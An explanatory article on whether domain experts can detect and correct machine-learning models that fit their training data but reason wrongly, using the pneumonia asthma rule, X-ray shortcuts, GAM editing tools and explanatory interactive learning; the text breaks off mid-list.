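# Can experts correct a model whose reasoning fits its training data but is wrong?

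## How a model can fit its data and still be wrong

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Usually, each example pairs some features (a patient's age, temperature and blood tests) with a label (whether the patient died). A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model's outputs come close to the labels. The procedure can use any feature that helps predict the label, and nothing in it specifies why a feature should matter. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that training tends to settle on features that are easy to learn or carry little noise, whether or not people would think them relevant.

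A model can learn a pattern that is really in its data and still give wrong answers when people use it, which we will call a data-consistent error. A domain expert, who knows the field but may not know machine learning (a physician, for example), may be the best person to recognize such an error. It is disputed whether experts can do this, and whether they can then correct the model.

Developers usually guard against a bad model with a held-out test. They set aside a random share of the examples before training and afterwards score the model on those alone. This exposes overfitting, in which a model has merely memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones. But because the split is random, a misleading pattern that runs through the whole collection appears in both portions, and a model that relies on it does well on the test too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious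 Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that image models with this problem score high throughout development, and their performance drops only when they move to a setting where the pattern is weaker or missing.

### The asthma rule

The standard example comes from the mid-1990s, when physicians and computer scientists, many of them at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted to treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and is what most patients prefer, and keep hospital beds for the rest. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They used eight methods to train models on 9,847 of these patients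 and tested the models on the other 4,352. The methods ranged from logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, to a neural network with about 600 adjustable weights.

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules that anyone could read. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that one night it came up with a surprising one: a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor. When the team raised the rule at the next project meeting, the physicians thought it over and said that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then admit them at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment works so well that fewer of them die than of pneumonia patients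 in general. (This was the doctors' inference. Caruana gives no count of how many asthmatics went to intensive care.)

The rule was dangerous for deciding whom to send home because it would have marked asthmatics as safe to treat without the care that had kept them alive. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), working on the same project, had already pointed out in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that the records covered only hospital patients, so any model trained on them relied on the assumption that patients who rarely died in hospital would do no worse at home. That assumption is false for asthmatics.

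The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the team decided against using them on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that on one dataset the neural network reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so it ranges from 0.5 for random guessing to 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

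A gap of 0.09 is large, but on the dataset of 14,199 patients the neural network led by only about 0.02, so how much predictive performance was lost by giving it up depended a good deal on the data. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, project members Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) found that a neural network was the best of 11 models on a smaller dataset that included outpatients. They argued that because the disease is so common and costly, even small gains in prediction would probably improve care.

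A less accurate method had found the asthma rule, and the team reasoned that the neural network had surely learned it too. They could deal with that by retraining without asthmatics, deleting the asthma feature, or relabeling the asthmatics in the training data as deaths. But according to Caruana and colleagues, they worried about what else the network might have learned that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could correct that by changing a single weight by hand.

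The worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the same data, and in it a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk. They suspect the same cause. The 1990s rules had included neither pattern.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A test set contains 1,000 pneumonia patients from a hospital that sent every asthmatic to intensive care and everyone else to an ordinary ward.

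| Invented figures | Asthma (200 patients) | No asthma (800 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Care in the records | intensive care | ordinary ward |
| Deaths in the records | 4 (2%) | 96 (12%) |
| Death rate if sent home (not in the records) | 30% | 15% |

A model that gives all 1,000 patients the same risk score has an AUC of 0.5. Adding the rule that asthma lowers risk gives the 800 patients without asthma a higher score than the 200 with it. With 100 deaths and 900 survivors, there are 90,000 ways to pair a patient who died with one who lived. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the patient who died had no asthma and the survivor did, which happens in 96 × 196 = 18,816 pairs. It ranks the opposite case wrongly, in 4 × 704 = 2,816 pairs. The other 68,368 pairs are ties and count half, so the AUC is (18,816 + 34,184) / 90,000, or 0.59. A model with the rule a doctor would expect, that asthma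 raises risk, would get 0.41, which is worse than having no rule.

Suppose the hospital now needs 200 beds and sends home the 200 patients with the lowest scores, who are the asthmatics. At a death rate of 30%, 60 of them die instead of 4, and total deaths rise from 100 to 156. If the hospital instead sends home 200 patients without asthma, 30 of them die rather than 24, and the total is 106. The rule that raised the test score therefore leads to 50 more deaths than sending home patients without asthma.

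The model has estimated P(death | asthma), which in these records is the same as P(death | asthma, intensive care), because every asthmatic received intensive care. The hospital needs P(death | asthma, sent home). A test set of a million asthmatics who received intensive care would give a more precise estimate of the 2% but no information about the 30%. No one could measure the 30% by experiment, because that would mean sending asthmatics home to see how many died.

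Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would be right to keep the asthma rule. Because the same pattern is sound for one use and harmful for another, we cannot tell from the records alone whether a model is wrong.

### Where such errors come from

Some errors that fit the data come from how people collected it. The clearest evidence is from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. They trained a neural network to recognize where an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the test images from the National Institutes of Health and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network could identify the hospital from the small metal markers that technicians place in the corner of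 the image, but also from most other regions of the image.

This matters because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% of the other hospital's. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two collections combined. A pneumonia model trained on both reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled version. When they sampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the model did about as well on images from Indiana (0.732) as on images from the training hospitals (0.739). When they put nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, the model relied more on the link between hospital and disease, and its score rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals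 but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

A shortcut is a feature, like the hospital's marker, that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Newer models still carry the information that makes this shortcut possible. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) covers large X-ray models meant for reuse across many tasks. A simple classifier using the internal representations of such models could identify the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with an accuracy of 0.857, and the institution, out of 37, with an accuracy of 0.466. This does not prove that the models' diagnoses depend on that information.

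Other errors arise because past decisions affected the outcomes in the data. Asthma is the standard example, and X-rays provide another. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many images labeled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube. A model may learn to detect tubes and then miss untreated patients in the emergency room, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Testing at a second hospital would probably expose a model that relies on the first hospital's markers, but a model that looks for tubes may well pass, because doctors elsewhere insert them too. Zech and colleagues warn that such models can generalize well and still be of little clinical use.

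A model can also learn a rule that holds on average but fails for a subgroup. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of a model that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, so a model that relies on the background is usually right, and a larger or more careful collection of photographs would not remove the correlation. But the model fails on a landbird standing by a lake. In the pneumonia data, the risk of death rises with age for patients without cancer. For those with cancer, the part of the model that combines age and cancer assigned the highest risk to the youngest, probably because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. A model with only one curve for age would underestimate the risk for young cancer patients, but its average score would hardly suffer because there are few of them.

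Researchers often call models with such faults "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to tiny involuntary movements of the person asking. It got 89% of the answers right when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to an image classifier trained to recognize horses. The classifier had excellent test accuracy, but it relied on a photographer's source tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in a widely used collection and that nobody had noticed. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to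 horse. The name suits shortcuts like this one better than it suits the asthma rule, which had a real medical cause behind it.

### Explanations, and the steps of a correction

Pfungst found the cue by putting blinders on the horse. To find what a model relies on, people usually start with an explanation of its answers, and there are different kinds of explanation.

A few types of model are simple enough to read directly. A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up one separately learned curve per feature, so a physician can look at the curve for age and see how much each year contributes to the predicted risk. Neural networks can't be read this way. The one that Zech and colleagues trained had almost seven million parameters. For such models, researchers have developed separate methods that produce explanations after training, called post hoc explanations. Feature attribution scores how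 much each part of the input counted toward the answer, often shown as a heatmap over the image. A counterfactual explanation is a copy of the input changed just enough to flip the model's answer. Concept-based methods measure how strongly an answer depends on a concept people have a word for. A more recent tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a network's internal activity into many features, some of which people can name. Language models can also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or with an answer.

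An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed, whether or not it sounds convincing. A GAM's curves are faithful because they are the model. The other kinds of explanation need to be checked for faithfulness.

Even with a faithful explanation, someone still has to notice the error, judge that it is one, and repair it. In the pneumonia project, Caruana remarks, noticing the asthma rule took no medical training once the rule was there to read. Judging it took physicians, who had to explain how a true pattern could mislead. Repairing it meant changing one weight. The rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain, so nobody knew there was anything to judge.

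Researchers disagree about how far domain experts can take these steps, and with what tools. Advocates of readable models say experts can find and edit errors themselves if they can read the whole model. Others would keep the neural network and have experts correct it through its explanations, for instance by marking the parts of an image that the model should ignore. More recently, some researchers working on large models have argued that experts can direct changes to the internal features or parameters behind an error. Critics of all three approaches say people should judge a model by testing its behavior on cases chosen to expose a fault, and should put little weight on how sensible its explanations look.

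## The view that experts can edit a model they can read in full

The physicians on the pneumonia project could judge the asthma rule because one of the methods produced rules they could read. Some researchers conclude more generally that experts can vet a model only if they can see all of it, and that they can then also repair it directly. The best-known advocates of this view are Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, who worked on the pneumonia project, and Cynthia Rudin of Duke University.

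Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that explaining an unreadable model after training can make matters worse, because the explanation may be wrong. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS, found that race mattered in the approximation, and concluded that it mattered in COMPAS too. But two formulas can give similar scores for different reasons, so the conclusion does not follow. A readable model needs no approximation. Rudin and colleagues claim only that people can decide whether to trust such a model, and may well decide not to.

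### How a GAM adds up a patient's risk

Caruana's group works with generalized additive models. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, a GAM with pairwise terms has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the predicted probability of death and xⱼ is the patient's value on feature j. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, which a reader sees as a heatmap. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

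Log-odds of 0 correspond to a risk of 50%, −1 to 27%, −2 to 12% and −3 to 5%. Adding one point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, whatever they were before.

Caruana and colleagues trained such a model in 2015 on the 14,199 pneumonia patients, each described by 46 features. They built the curves out of many small decision trees and repeated the training on 100 resamples of the data to put error bars on each curve. They then searched the remaining errors for pairs of features that mattered jointly and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The model has 56 terms, and a physician can look at every one.

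The curve for age, for example, is flat at −0.27 up to age 50. It reaches zero at about 70, +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. An 86-year-old has about 1.9 times the odds of death of an otherwise identical 50-year-old, because their scores differ by 0.62 and e^0.62 is 1.86.

The example below is an 86-year-old with asthma and a fever above 41.5°C, whose other features all contribute zero. The baseline corresponds to a death rate of 10%. A fever that high adds a point or more. The asthma value of −0.40 is invented, because Caruana and colleagues plot that term without stating its value.

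| | As learned | Asthma term set to zero | Asthma redrawn as a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Fever above 41.5°C | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total log-odds | −1.25 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Predicted risk of death | 22% | 30% | 39% |

Setting the asthma term to zero multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 1.5 for every patient with asthma. For an asthmatic under 50 with no fever, the predicted risk rises from 5.4% to 7.8%. If the hospital uses home treatment for everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, the edit moves this patient from home treatment to hospital care.

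Caruana and colleagues set up each term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average score and the other curves unchanged. But the model doesn't show which of the last two columns the editor should choose. A zero gives asthmatics the risk of an average patient, and most doctors would put their risk higher.

### What the readable model cost and what it exposed

The GAM with pairs reached an AUC of 0.857 on the pneumonia data, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many large decision trees. Caruana and colleagues did not retrain the 1990s neural network for comparison, but the GAM's 0.014 lead over logistic regression recovers most of the roughly 0.02 that the project gave up when it rejected the network.

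The result holds up fairly well elsewhere. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020), which Caruana co-wrote, compared methods on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. The best GAMs had the same average AUC, 0.866, as a tree-based method that could combine features freely. The one clear exception was a set of intensive-care records, where a random forest scored 0.860 and the best GAM 0.835, so a readable model can still be less accurate even on tables of medical data.

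The 2015 model exposed the suspect terms for chest pain and chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues proposed to investigate these terms and to delete or redraw them if early or aggressive treatment explained them. The curves also revealed faults in the records. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, meaning "normal" or "not measured". No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

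Fifty-six terms are few enough to read. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GAM with more than 4,000 terms, using 3,956 features, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They suggest sorting its terms by their effect on the patient at hand, and they show the six that raised the predicted risk most for each of three patients. This helps a doctor understand one prediction, but the doctor has not read the whole model. An error like the asthma rule lowers the predicted risk, so it would be near the bottom of such a list.

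They also warn against interpreting the curves as causal effects. Adding or removing a feature and retraining the model will change the curves for correlated features.

### Giving physicians the controls

In 2015 an editor still had to write code to change a curve. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe GAM Changer, a program that lets people change it with a mouse. Harsha Nori and Caruana of Microsoft Research were on the team. The user picks a feature, selects a stretch of its curve and applies a tool:

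- Interpolation replaces the stretch with a straight line between its ends.
- Alignment sets the whole stretch to the value at its left or right end, or to its average.
- Deletion sets it to zero.
- The monotonicity tool makes the stretch only rise or only fall.

The editor chooses whether the curve should rise or fall, and the monotonicity tool uses isotonic regression to find the curve closest to the original that moves in that direction, giving more weight to bins with more patients. Suppose the editor wants a rising curve, four neighboring bins have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and the middle two hold 30 and 10 patients. Only the middle pair is out of order, so the method replaces both scores with their weighted average, (30 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.3) / 40 = 0.45. The curve becomes 0.2, 0.45, 0.45, 0.6.

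After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected stretch, and for any subgroup the user chooses, such as women. It also lists the features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else. It logs every edit with a time and a comment, so a later reader can see who changed what and why, and can undo the edit.

A physician on the team used GAM Changer to edit a model he had trained on the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. The model was meant to predict which children should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label recorded whether a child had been treated, so a perfect score would only mean that the model reproduced the doctors' decisions. The physician shared his screen with three other researchers and discussed each change with them.

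He began with body temperature. The curve peaked at 96°F, but there is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so he interpolated across the peak. Between 103°F and 104°F the risk dipped. He suspected that doctors wait to see whether fever medicine works on these children, and so treat sepsis too late for the treatment to be counted in the records. As with the asthma problem, the dip may be real and still mislead. He flattened it. Above 104°F he found several small dips and forced the curve to rise. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," he said.

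He also wanted the predicted risk to rise with breathing rate, but he rejected a straight line because it would have erased a plateau. He recognized the plateau as coming from children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe somewhat fast and rarely need treatment for sepsis. The monotonicity tool kept it. The predicted risk fell at very low blood pressure, so he raised it there. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the program had readings in the lowest range, and most of those readings were probably errors, but he preferred a false alarm to a missed case.

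The sepsis model had an AUC of 0.865 before these edits. Wang and colleagues give no figure for afterwards.

A machine-learning researcher edited the pneumonia model while a second physician advised. The model's predicted risk dropped steeply after age 100. The physicians feared that very old patients would lose care they needed, so the group raised the risk for those patients to the level of slightly younger ones. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two of 5,000 patients, both survivors whom the edited model now classed as deaths. The group also smoothed a jump in risk between ages 86 and 87 and set the asthma term to zero.

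These sessions show that a physician can find suspicious stretches in a curve, give medical reasons for changing them and make the change within a single call. They are weak evidence about physicians in general, because both physicians belonged to the research team and researchers who knew the software sat in on the calls. No one compared the edited models with the originals on patients. Wang and colleagues say that accuracy on the old data is secondary and the real test is performance in use. They planned to monitor the sepsis model in a hospital.

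To see how outsiders would use the program, the researchers recruited seven data scientists through the website of a GAM software library. The participants spent about an hour using it on a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.14 on average for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment. All had seen implausible curves in their own work, and most already fixed them with cruder methods, such as dropping the feature. Two had to fix them because American lenders must explain a refusal to the applicant, and an implausible curve would lead to an implausible explanation.

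The participants could all read one of the curves equally well, but they disagreed about what the model should do. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income, and fell once they passed 8%. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, because people with no debt may have no experience of repaying any. Two of those five removed it anyway, one because he did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept it, and a fourth would not change it without asking a finance expert. Another participant preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, which he found more "objective" than editing by hand.

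The study does not show whether people can find errors on their own, because the researchers gave participants a list of suggested edits. The participants also knew machine learning, so the study does not show how domain experts without that training would do.

### Editing rules instead of curves

Many people find it more natural to state a rule than to redraw a curve. Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, built an early system for this at IBM Research. It describes a model's decisions as if-then rules, such as approving a loan if the applicant is over 26, earns more than $50,000 and has a master's degree. If a user raises the age limit to 30, the system changes the model's input rather than the model itself. For a 28-year-old applicant, it enters an age of 25 and runs the model again. The correction takes effect at once, but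 the user still does not read the underlying model.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, go further with a program called CoExplain, which converts a user's rules into a neural network and back. The user draws a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. Each test becomes a pair of artificial neurons: one gives 1 if the test holds, the other gives 1 if it fails. A path through the tree requires several tests to hold together. For two tests with outputs p and q, a further neuron computes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. Where several paths lead to the same answer, the last layer adds them and caps the sum at 1. The network therefore starts with the logic of the user's tree. (The program softens each test into a smooth step, so that training can shift the threshold.)

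Training on data can then improve the network. In the cautious setting, training changes only the thresholds, so "over 50" might become "over 54". In the bolder setting, it can add, remove or reorder tests, and a penalty keeps the result close to the user's version. To show the user the result, the program trains a new tree to imitate the network. On average, the tree gave the same answer as the network in about 97% of cases, so the user reads a close copy of the model.

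Chen and colleagues compared three versions with 43 people, nearly all of them students without special knowledge of the tasks. The tasks were predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the model's rules, another could edit them by hand, and a third could also ask CoExplain for improvements. To create a conflict, the researchers trained the model on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline drawn from a different part.

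| | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly anticipated the model's answer (heart disease, rules in view) | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on data like its training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on data like the guideline's | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Time spent editing | – | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

People who edited the model were better at predicting it, as one would expect, since they had written much of it. Editing by hand lowered accuracy on the original kind of data by 19 points, and CoExplain recovered about half of that loss. The edited models did better on the guideline's kind of data, although the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The experiment had given participants knowledge that suited those data, so it did not test whether an expert's own knowledge improves on the data.

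Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues watched 14 students write rules with a simpler editor. Most preferred rules that followed their own logic, even when the guideline was more accurate. "The more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic," one said. The students were also unsure where to set thresholds, and asked for help with that more than almost anything else.

Physicians may have the same trouble with numbers. In the 1990s, medical experts on the pneumonia project divided age and other measurements into ranges that made clinical sense. When Caruana and colleagues trained their GAM on those ranges instead of the raw values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. People seem to be better at judging whether a risk should rise or fall than at judging by how much, which favors tools like isotonic regression that require only the direction.

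*RuleEdit* (Lee and Teo, 2026) describes a study that included practicing clinicians. Its system uses videos of stroke patients raising a cup to the mouth to assess how well they move. It makes one assessment with a neural network and another with three simple rules, each of which applies thresholds to a single measurement. The screen shows where the two conflict. Of the 21 participants, nine were therapists experienced in stroke rehabilitation, and the others were students or health workers with little such experience. The participants' final judgments were right 69.7% of the time when they saw the network's output and a standard explanation, and 82.0% of the time when the screen also showed the conflicts with the rules.

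Participants then edited the rules. The system left the network unchanged and averaged its output with that of the edited rules. Before committing to an edit, participants saw a forecast of its effect on performance. In one condition, they also saw a map of how the patients would shift relative to one another. With the map, edits for a particular patient raised performance on that patient's cases by 36.38 points, compared with 11.50 without it. But a rule that fits how one patient compensates for a weak arm may not fit another, and performance fell by 5.05 points when Lee and Teo applied the edits across patients.

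The experienced therapists did not make better edits than the novices. Their gains for individual patients were 33.9 points, compared with 38.9 for the novices. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the preview, which let anyone discard an edit that scored badly, rather than from knowledge of stroke.

CoExplain and RuleEdit make editing easier, but they relax the original requirement that an expert see the whole model. In RuleEdit the network stays hidden, and the therapist gets no sign of anything it has learned that conflicts with none of the three rules.

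### Choosing a model instead of editing one

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) propose a different remedy in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, which is to compute all the simple models that predict about equally well and let the expert choose. The statistician Leo Breiman named the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same murder. Training methods usually return a single model, so an expert who dislikes something in it must ask for another, wait, and look again, a problem the paper calls the interaction bottleneck.

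The main example is a dataset on loan defaults from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, were right between 70% and 74% of the time, and a decision tree with only seven endpoints reached about 72%. But the models relied on different features. Scrambling the applicants' figures for revolving debt raised the error measure of logistic regression by 23%, but didn't change the error of a readable model that was at least as accurate. A bank that distrusts a feature can therefore often find a model that doesn't use it.

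The TreeFARMS algorithm lists every sufficiently good decision tree of limited size. For a dataset on reoffending, a companion program displays the best 1,365 trees and lets the user filter them. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for GAMs. For a given choice of features, the models that fit nearly as well as the best one lie roughly inside an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) around it. Software can search that region for a model that meets a requirement, such as risk never falling with age.

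Choosing among models has an advantage over editing one by hand, since every candidate is known to predict well on data like the training data. This is also a weakness when the error fits the data, because the candidates are selected using the same records that contain the misleading pattern. In the invented hospital of the previous section, a rule that asthma raises the risk ranked patients worse than chance, so a model built around it would never be a candidate. If few patients have asthma, ignoring it reduces accuracy only slightly, and the expert will probably find a candidate that does so. Someone may have to edit a model by hand, against the data, to make it treat asthma as a serious danger.

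It is also unclear how an expert should pick from such a long list. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), which works with 92 GAMs, describes the question of which model to show to whom as largely unexplored.

### When equally good models draw different curves

The existence of many good models also raises an objection. If several GAMs predict equally well but have different curves, a physician who studies one may be studying a pattern that comes from the software rather than the data. Chang and colleagues found that this happens. On the pneumonia data, GAMs trained in four different ways had AUCs between 0.850 and 0.853. On the reoffending data, one GAM showed no effect of race while another, almost exactly as accurate, showed a strong one.

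The choice of method can determine whether an expert sees an error. In the intensive-care records, the risk of death rises with blood pressure but dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively at these thresholds, which would make the dips an effect of treatment, like the asthma rule. GAMs built from trees showed the dips, but GAMs built from splines, which are smooth curves, smoothed them out, so a physician reading the spline models would not have seen them.

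Chang and colleagues reply that some GAMs deserve more trust than others. They ranked five methods on six criteria, including accuracy, how well each recovered curves the researchers had built into artificial data, and whether it revealed known oddities. The two tree-based methods ranked best overall, and one of them is the kind used in GAM Changer. But the ranking does not fully answer the objection, because the tree-based methods drew a jump at 225 even when the researchers had built in a smooth curve for blood pressure. A physician could mistake that jump for a treatment effect and edit the model to correct for an effect that was never in the data.

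A more basic reply is that each curve shows exactly what its own model computes, so the disagreement between curves is about the patients, not about the model. If a hospital is going to use a model, its physicians need to check that model's curve, even if another model would have produced a different one. This is enough to find dangerous behavior in a particular model, but it doesn't justify treating the curve as a medical discovery.

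Advocates of readable models also disagree about how many features a model should use. Rudin's group favors sparse models, which use few features and are quick to read. Chang and colleagues found that sparse GAMs can hide a bias, because the effect of a feature such as race may remain in other features that correlate with it. They prefer models that spread the effect over every relevant feature, so that a reader can see it. But these models have more curves to read, and nobody will read them all when there are thousands of features.

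A model that experts can read in full needs features that mean something on their own, like age or blood pressure. A generalized additive model (GAM) could give a radiologist a curve for every pixel of an X-ray, but no single curve would mean anything to her. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks currently have the advantage on images, sound and text, and they call for networks designed to show their intermediate steps.

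## The view that experts can correct a neural network through its explanations

Some researchers think experts can correct a neural network that nobody can read, as long as software can explain its individual answers and then retrain it on people's objections. A radiologist, for example, cannot check a neural network for X-rays curve by curve, but she can look at a heatmap of a single answer and object to it. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) present this approach as an addition to Cynthia Rudin's advice to use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. Their own advice is to "start interacting with explanations".

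Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting, two of the researchers on that paper, have developed the idea since 2018. It draws on work by Todd Kulesza and Simone Stumpf, who let people correct email filters, and by Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez, who penalized networks for using the wrong parts of an input. Wojciech Samek, who helped find the photographer's tag in the horse pictures, has worked on related methods that search a whole dataset for shortcuts.

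### Correcting a text classifier word by word

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues proposed that people correct a model in the same display that explains it. They argued that an explanation should be true to the model and leave out nothing important, without overwhelming the user. The user should be able to undo any correction, and the system should always act on corrections and show what each one changed.

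The prototype, EluciDebug, sorts messages about hockey and baseball into two folders. It uses naive Bayes, a simple method that estimates how often each word occurs in each folder and combines these estimates with the sizes of the folders. For each message, the screen shows which words affected the choice of folder and how strongly. Another panel lists every word the model uses, with a bar for each folder. The user can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down.

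Dragging a bar changes the model's estimate directly. Naive Bayes normally adds one imaginary occurrence of each word to the real count so that no estimate is zero. Suppose the model uses ten words, which occur a total of 90 times in the hockey messages, and "goalie" accounts for 4 of those. Its estimated frequency is (4 + 1) / (90 + 10), or 5%. If the user drags the bar until "goalie" has 11 imaginary occurrences, the estimate becomes (4 + 11) / (90 + 20), or 14%.

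Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Everyone started with a model trained on ten messages and had 30 minutes to improve it, with another 1,185 messages available. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

| Averages per person | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
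| Messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added | 34.5 | – |
| Model's score (F1), using the short word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Model's score (F1), using every word in the labeled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the model, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses messages on a topic or wrongly includes others. The EluciDebug users deleted most of the ten words the model had started with and built better models with far fewer labels. They also understood the model better, although most never grasped that the size of a folder affected the model's answers. But when the researchers retrained the models on every word in the labeled messages, the models from people who had only labeled messages performed better.

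Labels were so effective here because the model had too little training data. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of such studies, lists small training sets and naturally occurring artifacts in the data as separate sources of faults. More labels from the same source will not remove an artifact, so EluciDebug's results don't show that people can correct an error that fits the training data.

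An experiment by the developers of LIME, a widely used feature attribution method, provides better evidence on that. To explain a model's answer about a text, LIME deletes words at random, records how the answer changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. LIME uses only the model's answers, so it works on models that people cannot read.

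In 2016 the developers trained a classifier to distinguish posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one. It correctly classified 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same two subjects. The posts contained author names and header information that predicted the newsgroup but were unrelated to religion. The developers then hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read explanations of ten posts, each listing ten words, and marked words the classifier should not use. The developers deleted those words and retrained the classifier, then repeated the process with new people, for three rounds.

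Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know those pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. The workers also largely agreed on which words to delete. About 200 words were deleted to produce a finished classifier, and 174 of them had each been chosen by at least half the workers.

Here, people without training in machine learning repaired a real error that fit the training data. The task suited them because anyone can see that a word from an email header is irrelevant to religion. It also suited the method of repair, because text is already divided into words and deleting a word removes it completely. Images aren't divided into parts like this. The pixels that show a hospital's marker in one X-ray may show a shoulder in the next, so people can't simply delete the marker as a feature.

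### The interactive loop

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, described a general procedure for any kind of model and named it explanatory interactive learning. Their program, CAIPI, works as follows:

1. It trains a model on the few labeled examples available.
2. It selects an unlabeled example, usually one on which the model is unsure.
3. It shows the user the model's answer and an explanation from LIME, such as the parts of an image that counted most.
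4. The user checks both and corrects them if necessary.
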